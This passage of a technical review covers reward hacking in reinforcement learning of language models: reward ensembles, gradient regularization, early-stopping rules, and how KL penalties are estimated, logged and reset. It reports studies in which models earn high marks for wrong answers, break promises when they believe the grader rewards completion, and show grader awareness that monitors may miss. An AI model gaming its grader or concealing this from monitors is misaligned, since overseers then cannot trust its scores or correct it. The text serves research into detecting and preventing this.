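Other methods try to keep the reward accurate instead of limiting drift. Developers can train several reward models and use their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. The lowest score won't overstate a response's true reward if at least one model doesn't overrate that response. But models trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) cites earlier evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't stop policies from exploiting features that every model overrates.

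The paper's own comparison gave mixed results. With a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarize, an ensemble of three reward models lowered the win rate from 21% to 6%. On general instructions, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate from about 27% to 38%. Each member was smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, but using larger members didn't fix the summarization result. Full-sized members also take more memory, though they can still be used with large models.

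Ono and colleagues propose a method that takes less compute and needs only one reward model. It reduces or even reverses a response's influence on training if a small change to the reward model's final layer would move the response from above average to below average, or vice versa. This raised the summarization win rate to 60% with almost no extra compute. But with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), true reward collapsed with or without the method, so the method does not replace a limit on drift.

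*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient, which measures how quickly average proxy reward changes as the model's parameters change. Training then favours flat optima, where small changes to the model barely affect average proxy reward. The reasoning is that true reward should be similar for similar responses, so a proxy that scores two similar responses very differently is probably wrong about at least one.

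On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 59.2% with this method and 52.8% with a KL penalty. On school maths problems marked by a weak AI judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.8% accuracy with the method and 55.5% with a KL penalty. With neither, the model learned to get high marks for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The method lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

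These results are a good reason to use gradient regularization, but they don't give a reviewer a bound on harm. The method doesn't limit how far the model drifts, and its supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. According to the paper, a proxy could also have a flat optimum in the wrong place, and the method could then cause reward hacking while the logged gradient size looked reassuring.

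## When does early stopping protect true reward?

Developers can also end the run before optimizing the proxy does much damage, without changing the training objective. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty affected gold reward in much the same way as stopping early, so a well-timed stop might do as much good as a penalty. But it is hard to choose when to stop without seeing true reward.

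Some developers fix the number of training steps before the run begins. Others stop when a held-out measure starts to fall. This is a score that training does not optimize, such as human ratings of answers to a separate set of prompts. Developers could also calculate a stopping point from a bound on how wrong the proxy can be. This gives a guarantee, but the bound is very hard to find for a language model.

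### A fixed number of steps

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a step limit and the reason for it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the training of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Automatic checkers scored R1's work in maths, code and logic, and reward models scored helpfulness and safety on general requests. The last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and the team used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. This tight limit applied only to the rewards the team trusted less. R1-Zero, a sister model that learned from automatic checkers alone, trained for 10,400 steps.

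That last stage still raised the model's score from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard, two tests in which an AI judge compares answers, while most knowledge and maths scores changed little. Arena-Hard is not an independent check, because the team built training data for the helpfulness reward model by having an earlier DeepSeek model compare pairs of answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format. Some of the gain may come from training the model to suit that style of judging.

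How far 400 steps move a model depends on the other training settings. In R1's first stage, each step was one update on 512 responses at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the last stage kept most of these settings. If another developer copied the 400-step limit but doubled the learning rate, and each update then moved the model twice as far, the run would end with about four times the KL, because KL without a penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the original limit stopped training at the peak of true reward, the copied run would keep only 61% of the peak gain on Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for reinforcement learning. A reviewer should accept a step limit only for the reward model, learning rate, batch size and mix of prompts that the developers tested it with, and should ask what KL the run had reached when it stopped.

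### Waiting for the score to turn down

A stopping rule based on a held-out measure adjusts to the training recipe, but the measure's curve can mislead. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained small models to answer questions with a search tool, using three versions of the reward and several random seeds. With a reward for word overlap with the correct answer, held-out accuracy in one run collapsed between steps 130 and 190. With a different seed, accuracy under the same reward peaked at step 310, the end of the run. A reward for exact matches alone also improved accuracy late in the longest run. A rule that stopped at the first sharp drop, or always at step 180, could have missed these later gains.

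But real downturns are easy to miss because true reward is fairly flat near its peak. Suppose training raises a pass rate from 50% to 70% at the peak. On Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, doubling the KL from there loses 8% of the gain, or 1.6 percentage points. If the developers test each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) on a separate set of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 2.9 points. They would need about 6,600 prompts per checkpoint for a 1.6-point drop to equal two standard errors. Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts lowers this number, but the decline will often become clear only well past the peak.

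Developers who detect a problem late can still save the final model by going back to an earlier checkpoint. Late detection matters more for an agent that acts on real systems during training, because going back doesn't undo what the agent did.

Developers who use a held-out measure to choose a checkpoint also begin to optimize that measure. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 70%, and the developers test each on 500 fresh prompts. The best measured rate will be about 3.8 points too high on average, just by luck. With 200 checkpoints from ten runs, it will be 5.6 points too high. The developers can remove this bias by testing the chosen checkpoint on a second set of prompts that they use only once.

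Fresh prompts don't help if the measure is wrong. A judge that overrates confident answers will still favour the most confident checkpoint on new prompts. Choosing among 20 checkpoints is much weaker optimization than thousands of training updates, so one choice may do little harm. The measure becomes less trustworthy when developers also use it to tune rewards, data and prompts over many runs.

Harm can also occur while the average is still rising. If 99.9% of responses improve by one point and the other 0.1% get 500 points worse, the average still rises by about half a point. A reviewer should therefore ask for separate curves for the worst responses and for the kinds of harm that matter most.

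### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring true reward during training. They studied tasks with finitely many situations and actions. Each policy in such a task has an occupancy measure, a list of numbers recording how often it is expected to take each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. A reward function is a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the policy's average total reward.

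This turns the problem into geometry. The possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. Each reward function is a direction, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction.

We can represent each policy as a point in a fenced field. Its proxy reward is how far north it lies, and its true reward is how far north-east. Training starts in the middle and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest, which is due north. Each metre adds 1 to the proxy reward and 0.71 to the true reward, because the two directions are 45° apart.

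After 10 metres it meets a fence that runs 20° north of west, and it can now get further north only by following the fence. Each metre along the fence raises proxy reward by 0.34 but lowers true reward by 0.42, because the fence also leads west. After about 17 metres along the fence, true reward is back to its starting value, while proxy reward has risen from 10 to nearly 16.

The fence limits which moves are possible but changes neither reward function. An agent can't take an action more than 100% of the time, so at some point it can raise proxy reward only by giving up something else that may contribute to true reward. True reward doesn't fall along every fence. If this one ran 60° north of west, each metre along it would still add 0.26 to true reward.

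### A stop based on the angle

Now suppose the developers don't know the direction of true reward, but they do know that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. Some reward within that range will fall if training moves in a direction more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's. The proxy gain per unit of distance equals the length of the proxy vector times the cosine of the angle between the vector and the move. So the developers should stop when

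proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

The length here includes only the part of the reward that distinguishes one policy from another. In the field, the proxy vector has length 1, so the threshold is sin 45°, or 0.71. Moving along the fence gains only 0.34 per metre, so the rule stops training at the fence. If the developers knew that true reward was within 15° of north, the threshold would be 0.26 and training could safely continue along the fence.

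Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path, provided the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks as training goes on. The gain shrinks this way under steepest ascent, the method in the field example, and they expect most training algorithms to behave similarly. If the gain shrinks unevenly, training may stop at a poor point, but true reward still won't have fallen before then. They also derive an objective that does better than picking a point on one path. It rewards the part of the policy's vector that points along the proxy and subtracts tan θ times the part at right angles to it.

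Two details in the paper need correcting before anyone uses the rule. The inequality in the pseudocode is reversed, so training would continue when it should stop. The theorem allows angles up to 180° but fails above 90°, where the sine shrinks even though any move could lower some possible true reward.

The team tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, a grid with a cliff, branching trees and tasks with random transitions. They drew pairs of random reward functions and mixed each pair to get ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, but it never fell with the stopping rule.

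The perfect record is weak evidence about practice, because the researchers made both reward functions and could compute the angle between them. With the right angle, the theorem rules out a fall in true reward. The 19.3% depends on how they drew the random rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real reward models fail. The most useful result is that stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small. The rule stops training as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even if most would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

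### Finding the angle for a language model

A reviewer would need evidence for an upper bound on the angle. Setting the bound too high forgoes some reward, but setting it too low removes the guarantee, and true reward could then fall as far as it would without a stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments of true reward, or from the method and amount of data used to produce the reward model.

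With a language model, it isn't clear which responses should count toward the angle. If each complete response to a prompt is one action, the cosine of Karwowski and colleagues' angle is the correlation between proxy and true reward over all possible token strings, weighted equally. Nearly all those strings are gibberish, and nobody knows how a reward model scores most of them.

Weighting responses by their probability under the reference model gives a more useful angle. It also connects the rule to the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the proxy gain has to exceed √(1 − r²) × √chi-squared. If the correlation r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine. The two conditions have the same form but measure distance differently, and Karwowski and colleagues apply theirs to each step instead of to the whole change. For a given correlation, the rule works out as follows:

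| Correlation | Angle | Stop when gain per unit of distance falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 14% of the highest possible rate |
| 0.9 | 26° | 44% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 87% |

Ordinary sampling error is manageable. If 200 human ratings give a correlation of 0.8 and the scores are roughly Gaussian, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.84. Using the more cautious value of 0.74 raises the threshold only from 60% to 67%.

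Rare responses are a much bigger problem. In the earlier example with fabricated sources, the correlation under the reference model is 0.82, an angle of 35°. Weighting the three responses equally gives an angle of 152°, so the two rewards point in nearly opposite directions. The 35° angle describes the reference model well, but the 152° angle becomes more relevant as training makes the fabricated answer more common. A reviewer who has ratings only for the reference model's typical responses can't bound the angle for the responses that training will favour.

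### A change that the score may not show

Any stopping rule based on test scores also assumes that the model behaves well for reasons that will still apply outside the test. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to do what the developers want, or to work out what its grader (the automatic process that scores it) will reward. A model that has learned either one gives the same answers whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

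In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capability, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented articles, memos and similar documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

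At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader again rose during training, while behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

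In a basic validity test, the team trained three models to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and the method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks. But the honesty result compares only two checkpoints of one run, and the documents made the models more honest overall, probably by drawing attention to promises. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't produce this change in every model.

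Where it does, a held-out score could keep rising throughout training, so a rule that stops training only when the score falls would let it continue. Reading the model's written reasoning may not help much either. In separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, both o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, although the gap between them was much larger in the promise test.

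Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) models mathematically how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

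A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a run divides its updates equally among ten environments, and a habit reinforced by every update has its odds multiplied by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A trick that works in only one environment gets a tenth of the reinforcement, so its odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7. A strategy that works in all ten gets the full increase and would overtake the trick even if it began ten million times rarer. Stopping halfway would reduce the general strategy's relative gain from a factor of about 66 million to about 8,000, so early stopping could keep it from overtaking the trick. A separate step limit for each environment would not, because the general strategy accumulates reinforcement across all ten.

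This complicates the usual advice to make training more varied when a model exploits a proxy. Variety reduces the reward from narrow tricks, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker may score just as well as a model with the intended aims, in which case training would not select for those aims.

### Signals that come before the downturn

Developers can look for warning signs in the quantities that drive training. Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to relate the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of reproductive success. In the paper's toy example, reward depends only on an action's quality, but a separate trait is correlated with quality. Training still makes the trait more common if the correlation is positive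 and less common if it is negative.

Without measuring true reward, a developer can expect flattery to increase if flattering responses to a prompt score higher than the others early in training. The forecast also needs the trait's starting frequency, as in the sycophancy formula from Shapira and colleagues. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, together with its advantage under the reward, predicted its later course better than frequency alone. A related formula, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in each component of reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Those gains were in proxy reward, so the result supports the account of how training moves a model more than it supports any forecast of harm.

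Early forecasts are valuable because growth of this kind looks slow at first. A behaviour that starts at 1% and whose odds double every 50 steps reaches 4% at step 100, 14% at step 200 and 72% at step 400. By step 100, developers could have measured the behaviour's advantage and predicted its later growth, as long as the advantage stayed constant.

Developers can apply the same idea to true reward, which peaks under the penalized optimum when the line through a plot of true reward against proxy reward becomes flat. In the fabricated-sources example, the slope is 0.87 for the reference model and 0.10 at β = 1, where average true reward is still rising. If people rated 1,000 responses from each checkpoint, developers would see the slope fall sharply before the average began to decline. This works only if the raters recognize fabricated sources. The warning also comes only once training has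 begun to make fabrication more common, because 1,000 responses from the reference model would include about one fabricated answer.

Signals can also come from a model's internal activations. Højmark and colleagues cite reports by the AI company Anthropic on its Claude models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads these activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers trained on the activations could distinguish more hackable environments from less hackable ones, and this distinction grew during training. When the developers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests the representation was helping it earn reward. Such monitors could detect changes that don't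 appear in test scores, but nobody has yet shown what reading should stop a run.

Developers can also plant "canaries", test problems that are easy to pass by cheating, and watch whether the model starts to exploit them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* studies how well canaries reveal the start of reward hacking. The group first tried to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, mainly on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. These attempts failed, so they could not show how well canaries detect it.

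All of these signals become less reliable if the model learns to recognize them. OpenAI found that by the end of capability-focused training, a model's reasoning about tests and graders was so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being evaluated. Developers make this problem worse when they train against a monitor or use its readings to choose checkpoints, because this favours models that don't trigger it. They could reduce the risk by keeping at least one signal out of both training and checkpoint selection, and showing it only to the reviewer until the run ends.

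## What limits do published training runs report, and does the logged KL mean what it says?

Developers who publish their training recipes usually give a penalty coefficient or a number of steps. They seldom give the KL divergence in nats, which a reviewer could compare with a budget. Even when a run logs its KL, the logged value can be wrong or misleading in several ways.

Most recent recipes for reasoning models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, often 16, and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The standard version divides the difference by the group's standard deviation and includes a KL penalty.

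### The published record

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001 and describes how often the team replaced the reference model. DeepSeek's later reports give less detail. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varied by subject, but its account of the training algorithm gives no values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says only that its settings were close to those in earlier work.

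Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) both give a coefficient for the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's first reasoning models, both report removing the penalty altogether. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped it, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training.

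| Training run | KL penalty coefficient | Other settings that affect drift |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 0.001 | 10,400 steps, reference replaced every 400 |
| R1, first stage (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 0.001 | Reference replaced every 400 steps |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*) | 0.001 | 90 steps |
| NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model (*Scaling Up RL*) | 0.0001 | Reference reset several times |
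| *DAPO* | No penalty | Clipping of each update |
| *Magistral* | No penalty | Clipping of each update |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by subject, values not given | Thousands of steps |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | "Closely aligned" with earlier reports | Final stage copies more than ten teacher models |

Every entry in the table is a setting, not a measurement of how far the model moved or a maximum distance it was allowed to move. NVIDIA's report does plot KL during training, and the team watched it when deciding whether to intervene. The DAPO team complained in March 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek had both withheld key details of how they trained their reasoning models, so public information may be most limited for some of the most capable systems.

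The KL coefficients are also a poor guide to drift. R1-Zero and Phi-4-reasoning-plus both used β = 0.001, but R1-Zero trained for about 116 times as many steps at a learning rate 60 times as high. Even within one run, the penalty's strength relative to the reward varies from prompt to prompt, because GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. A one-point reward gap becomes 2 points when half of a group's 16 responses are right and 4.1 points when only one is, so the same β restrains the model about half as much in the second case.

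### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

The DAPO team argued that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point, so restricting drift is unnecessary. Mistral observed that under GRPO the model diverges substantially even with the KL penalty, and judged that keeping a copy of the reference model was not worth the compute. The DAPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter model. A reference copy of that size takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and it has to process every sampled response.

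Developers also trusted their rewards more. DAPO's reward comes from a rule that compares the final answer with the known correct one, because learned reward models are prone to exploitation. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks for the same reason.

These are good arguments against a tight limit, but the first two don't show that large drift is safe. A weak penalty would also produce what Mistral observed. At β = 0.001, one point of reward offsets 1,000 nats of KL. The argument about computation applies to a penalty computed at every update. A developer who drops the penalty can still keep the original weights and measure KL on a thousand responses from each checkpoint, which takes little computation by comparison.

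The KL penalty's effect on performance depends on the task and the starting model. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for maths. Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems and found that performance generally fell as the penalty coefficient β rose. The DAPO team raised accuracy on a maths competition from 30% to 50%, but their comparison of individual changes did not include removing the penalty, so the gain is not evidence for removing it.

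*APO* (2025), a study of training models to reason about images, reports that the model learned faster without a KL penalty and did better at most points in training. Later its reasoning declined, while the penalized model kept improving. The penalized model also did better on general tests throughout, which the researchers attribute to less forgetting. NVIDIA's team similarly found a small penalty useful, and suggested that the case for removing it applies mainly to base models, which have had no fine-tuning. Their starting model could already reason coherently, so staying near it had some value.

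A penalty can also help keep training stable. In large training runs, some machines generate responses with old weights while others update the model. Shah and colleagues trained models on responses that lagged by 5, 10 or 20 updates, and two of the four versions of the penalty they tried stabilized training that was otherwise unstable.

The penalty may also affect response length. In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of translation, responses grew longer once the researchers removed the penalty. Most of the improvement in translation quality came before that growth, with or without a penalty. None of these performance results shows whether the penalty prevents cheating.

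### Varying the penalty and measuring reward hacking

The gradient regularization study trained two small models on school maths problems, once with a rule-based checker and once with a weak AI judge. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems.

| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
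| Weak AI judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Weak AI judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the checker, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the penalty kept the larger model from failing, while the smaller model's improvement was within the variation between runs. The case for dropping the penalty is therefore reasonable when the reward is hard to exploit, but much weaker when another AI assigns the reward.

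A rule-based reward can still push training in an unwanted direction. In a separate run on harder maths problems, with no penalty, accuracy after step 250 rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth of questions and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. The changes are small, but they happened even though the checker was marking answers correctly throughout.

Stronger penalties do not reliably prevent hacking by themselves. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter AI judge to train an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended tasks, with no penalty and with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as assessed by a much larger model, was similar at every setting. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward, but conflicts with the rescue of the larger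 maths model. Comparing coefficients can't explain the conflict, because the judge and maths experiments used different reward scales and may have allowed very different amounts of drift.

A penalty can preserve errors that training would otherwise remove. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training made those answers rarer. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A strong penalty pulls the mix of accepted answers back toward the reference model's, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of imperfect checkers, states that the penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction.

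### Three estimates of the same number

Developers estimate KL from sampled responses, and there are three common formulas. Let d be the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the trained model's. Then

k1 = −log d

k2 = (log d)² / 2

k3 = d − 1 − log d

The earlier example of flattery shows how they differ. The reference model flatters 10% of the time and the trained model 50%, so the true KL is 0.51 nats. If a single token decides between flattering and plain, the estimates are:

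| Sampled response | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Plain | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

k1 is correct on average, but its individual values vary widely and can be negative. k2 is never negative, but it is biased, here by 44%. k3 is also never negative, and it is correct on average because d averages 1 over the trained model's outputs, so adding d − 1 doesn't change the average. In this example, the added term also cancels much of the noise. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives these averages for the general case and notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT used k1, while DeepSeekMath, the model for which DeepSeek introduced GRPO, used k3.

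Even though k3 is correct on average, the logged value can understate drift when training has nearly eliminated something the reference model often did. Suppose the reference model chooses equally between two responses, and training reduces one of them to once in 10,000 responses. The true KL is 0.69 nats. For the common response, k3 is only 0.19, and for the rare one it is about 4,990. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing the rare one, and the log would then show 0.19 nats, less than a third of the true value. In the same sample, k1 would give 0.69.

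Developers can avoid most of this problem by computing the KL at each position in a response exactly. A model assigns a probability to every possible token at each position, so they can sum over the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek's V4 team did this in its final training stage with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. If developers use the same calculation for their logs, the only remaining sampling error comes from which responses they happened to draw.

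### When the update reduces a different quantity

A logged KL can be accurate even when the penalty does something other than reduce that KL. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two places to put the penalty. PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, so a high KL estimate makes a response less likely, just as a bad score would. GRPO usually adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and the software differentiates the estimate directly.

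DeepSeek's reason for the second choice is that subtracting the penalty from the reward penalizes the model for all the KL in a response, which may discourage long answers. But differentiating the estimate directly holds the samples fixed, so it ignores how changing the model also changes which responses it samples.

With k1 in the loss, the omission removes the penalty's effect entirely. In each update, the penalty pushes down the probability of the sampled response. Averaged over the model's own responses, these pushes cancel because the probabilities add up to one. A log could therefore show a nonzero β and a correct KL while the penalty exerted no restraint on average. Shah and colleagues found that this version either behaved like training without a penalty or became unstable, probably because it adds noise.

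They worked out the gradient (the direction and size of the update) for k1 and k3 in both places, then trained models with each. The gradient of k2 comes from other work. The table assumes the responses come from the current model.

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient, stable training | No effect on average, often unstable |
| k2 | Not tested | Correct gradient for the estimate's unit, token or response |
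| k3 | Wrong gradient, training collapsed | Gradient of the KL in the opposite order, stable training |

The standard version of GRPO uses k3 in the loss. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both describe k3 as an unbiased estimator, which is true of its value but not of the gradient this version produces. The value of k2 is biased, but its derivative is the log ratio times the gradient of the log-probability, which on average is the gradient of the intended KL.

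KL in the opposite order, averaged over the reference model's outputs, is a weaker guard against new behaviour. Suppose a behaviour goes from one in a million in the reference model to 10% in the trained model. The usual KL is about 1.06 nats, but the opposite-order KL is only 0.11. If a single token decides the behaviour, the intended penalty pushes its odds down about ten times as hard as k3 does when used in the loss. The logged average of k3 would still estimate the usual KL, which is not the quantity being penalized.

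At β = 0.001, neither version would do much against a one-point reward for the behaviour, because even the intended push would be about 86 times weaker than the reward's. The difference between the versions matters more at larger coefficients. At β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model did better with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, with average relative improvements of 6% on maths tests and 19% on college science questions. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show which version prevents more reward hacking.

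DeepSeek later changed its estimator. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that when the current model makes a token far less likely than the reference model does, k3's gradient gives that token an enormous weight. In the two-response example above, the weight would be about 5,000. The noise this creates can build up and destabilize training. The team now multiplies k3 by the current model's probability of the token divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This corrects the gradient of the KL at each token but leaves out a token's effect on the KL of later tokens, so it does not give the gradient of the KL for the whole response. Because of the correction, the same β would describe different penalties in R1 and V3.2.

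Other tests support the concern about gradients. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them. A common token-level estimate, meant to reduce noise, made little progress, while the plain version of the estimate steadily lowered the KL. When the two models were already close, the choice of divergence made no significant practical difference. An implementation error may therefore go unnoticed in a short pilot and matter only once the model has drifted far.

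In diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, the choice of estimator can depend on the unit the penalty applies to. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the penalty to whole responses. k3 then takes the exponential of the full difference in log-probability, so a difference of 20 nats becomes a factor of about 485 million. Switching to k2 allowed stable learning on Sudoku puzzles. *MDPO* (2025) also uses k2 for diffusion models, although its preliminary tests showed little difference between k2 and k3.

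A reviewer therefore needs the penalty's code as well as its coefficient. A simple test is to start from a model that has already drifted from the reference and train it briefly with the reward set to zero. If the penalty works, the model should move back towards the reference, and the KL measured over whole responses should fall.

### From tokens to episodes

Long reasoning makes the gap between per-token and per-episode KL much larger. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 10,000-token episode. Under the bound on rare behaviour, 100 nats would allow the trained model to adopt, in every episode, any behaviour that the reference model shows more than about four times in 10⁴⁴ attempts. Much of the drift may be harmless changes in wording, but the total KL can't confirm this.

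Total KL per response can also rise while KL per token stays steady or falls. If responses grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens while the average falls from 0.01 to 0.006 nats per token, the log appears to improve, but KL per response rises from 10 to 60 nats. R1-Zero's responses grew throughout training, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, this would raise the KL of a maximum-length response from 328 to 655 nats. In the Mixtral experiment, halving the KL per token did not make the silent teacher behave more normally.

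Multiplying the logged average KL per token by the average response length gives the correct average KL per response only if the developers averaged over all tokens at once. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a KL of 10 nats, and another has 9,900 tokens and a KL of 9.9 nats. The true average is 9.95 nats per response. Pooling all the tokens gives about 0.002 nats per token, and multiplying by the average length of 5,000 tokens recovers the true average. But if the developers average within each response and then across responses, they log about 0.05 nats per token, and the same multiplication gives about 250 nats. The original GRPO loss averages within each response first, while DAPO pools the tokens, so a log could follow either convention. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by recording the summed KL of each response and reporting the average and maximum.

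### When the reference model moves

A KL figure also needs a fixed starting point. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which divides the run into 26 stretches. The team wanted to keep training stable without forcing the model to stay close to its starting point. NVIDIA's researchers also replaced the reference model during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that they were trying to solve a problem with fixed references, where after a few hundred steps the KL can dominate the objective and stall learning.

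Each reset of the reference model brings the measured KL back to zero, so a cap on each stage doesn't cap the total. If the original model shows a behaviour once in a million attempts and the cap is 1 nat per stage, the behaviour's rate can reach 9.5% by the end of the first stage. With a fixed reference, it could not go higher in later stages. If the developers reset the reference after each stage, it can reach about 68% in the second stage and 100% in the third.

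If the score is Gaussian and every stage pushes in the same direction, total KL grows with the square of the number of stages, so it is more than the sum of the stages' KLs. Ten stages of 1 nat each would then put the model 100 nats from its starting point, and 26 stages would put it 676 nats away.

NVIDIA's team reset the reference when test scores declined or stopped improving, and recommended doing so after spikes in KL. This makes sense for performance, since a reset restored progress after the first run became unstable, and the finished model beat its starting point by 14.7 percentage points on maths and 13.9 on coding. But if the KL penalty is meant as a safety limit, a reset after a spike removes the restraint just when the log shows unusual drift. A spike should instead prompt someone to read the responses that caused it.

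Resets do not necessarily harm true reward. In the gradient regularization study, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a stronger reward model. They made no real difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family. Developers can keep this benefit and still enforce a budget by measuring KL from the original model before each reset.

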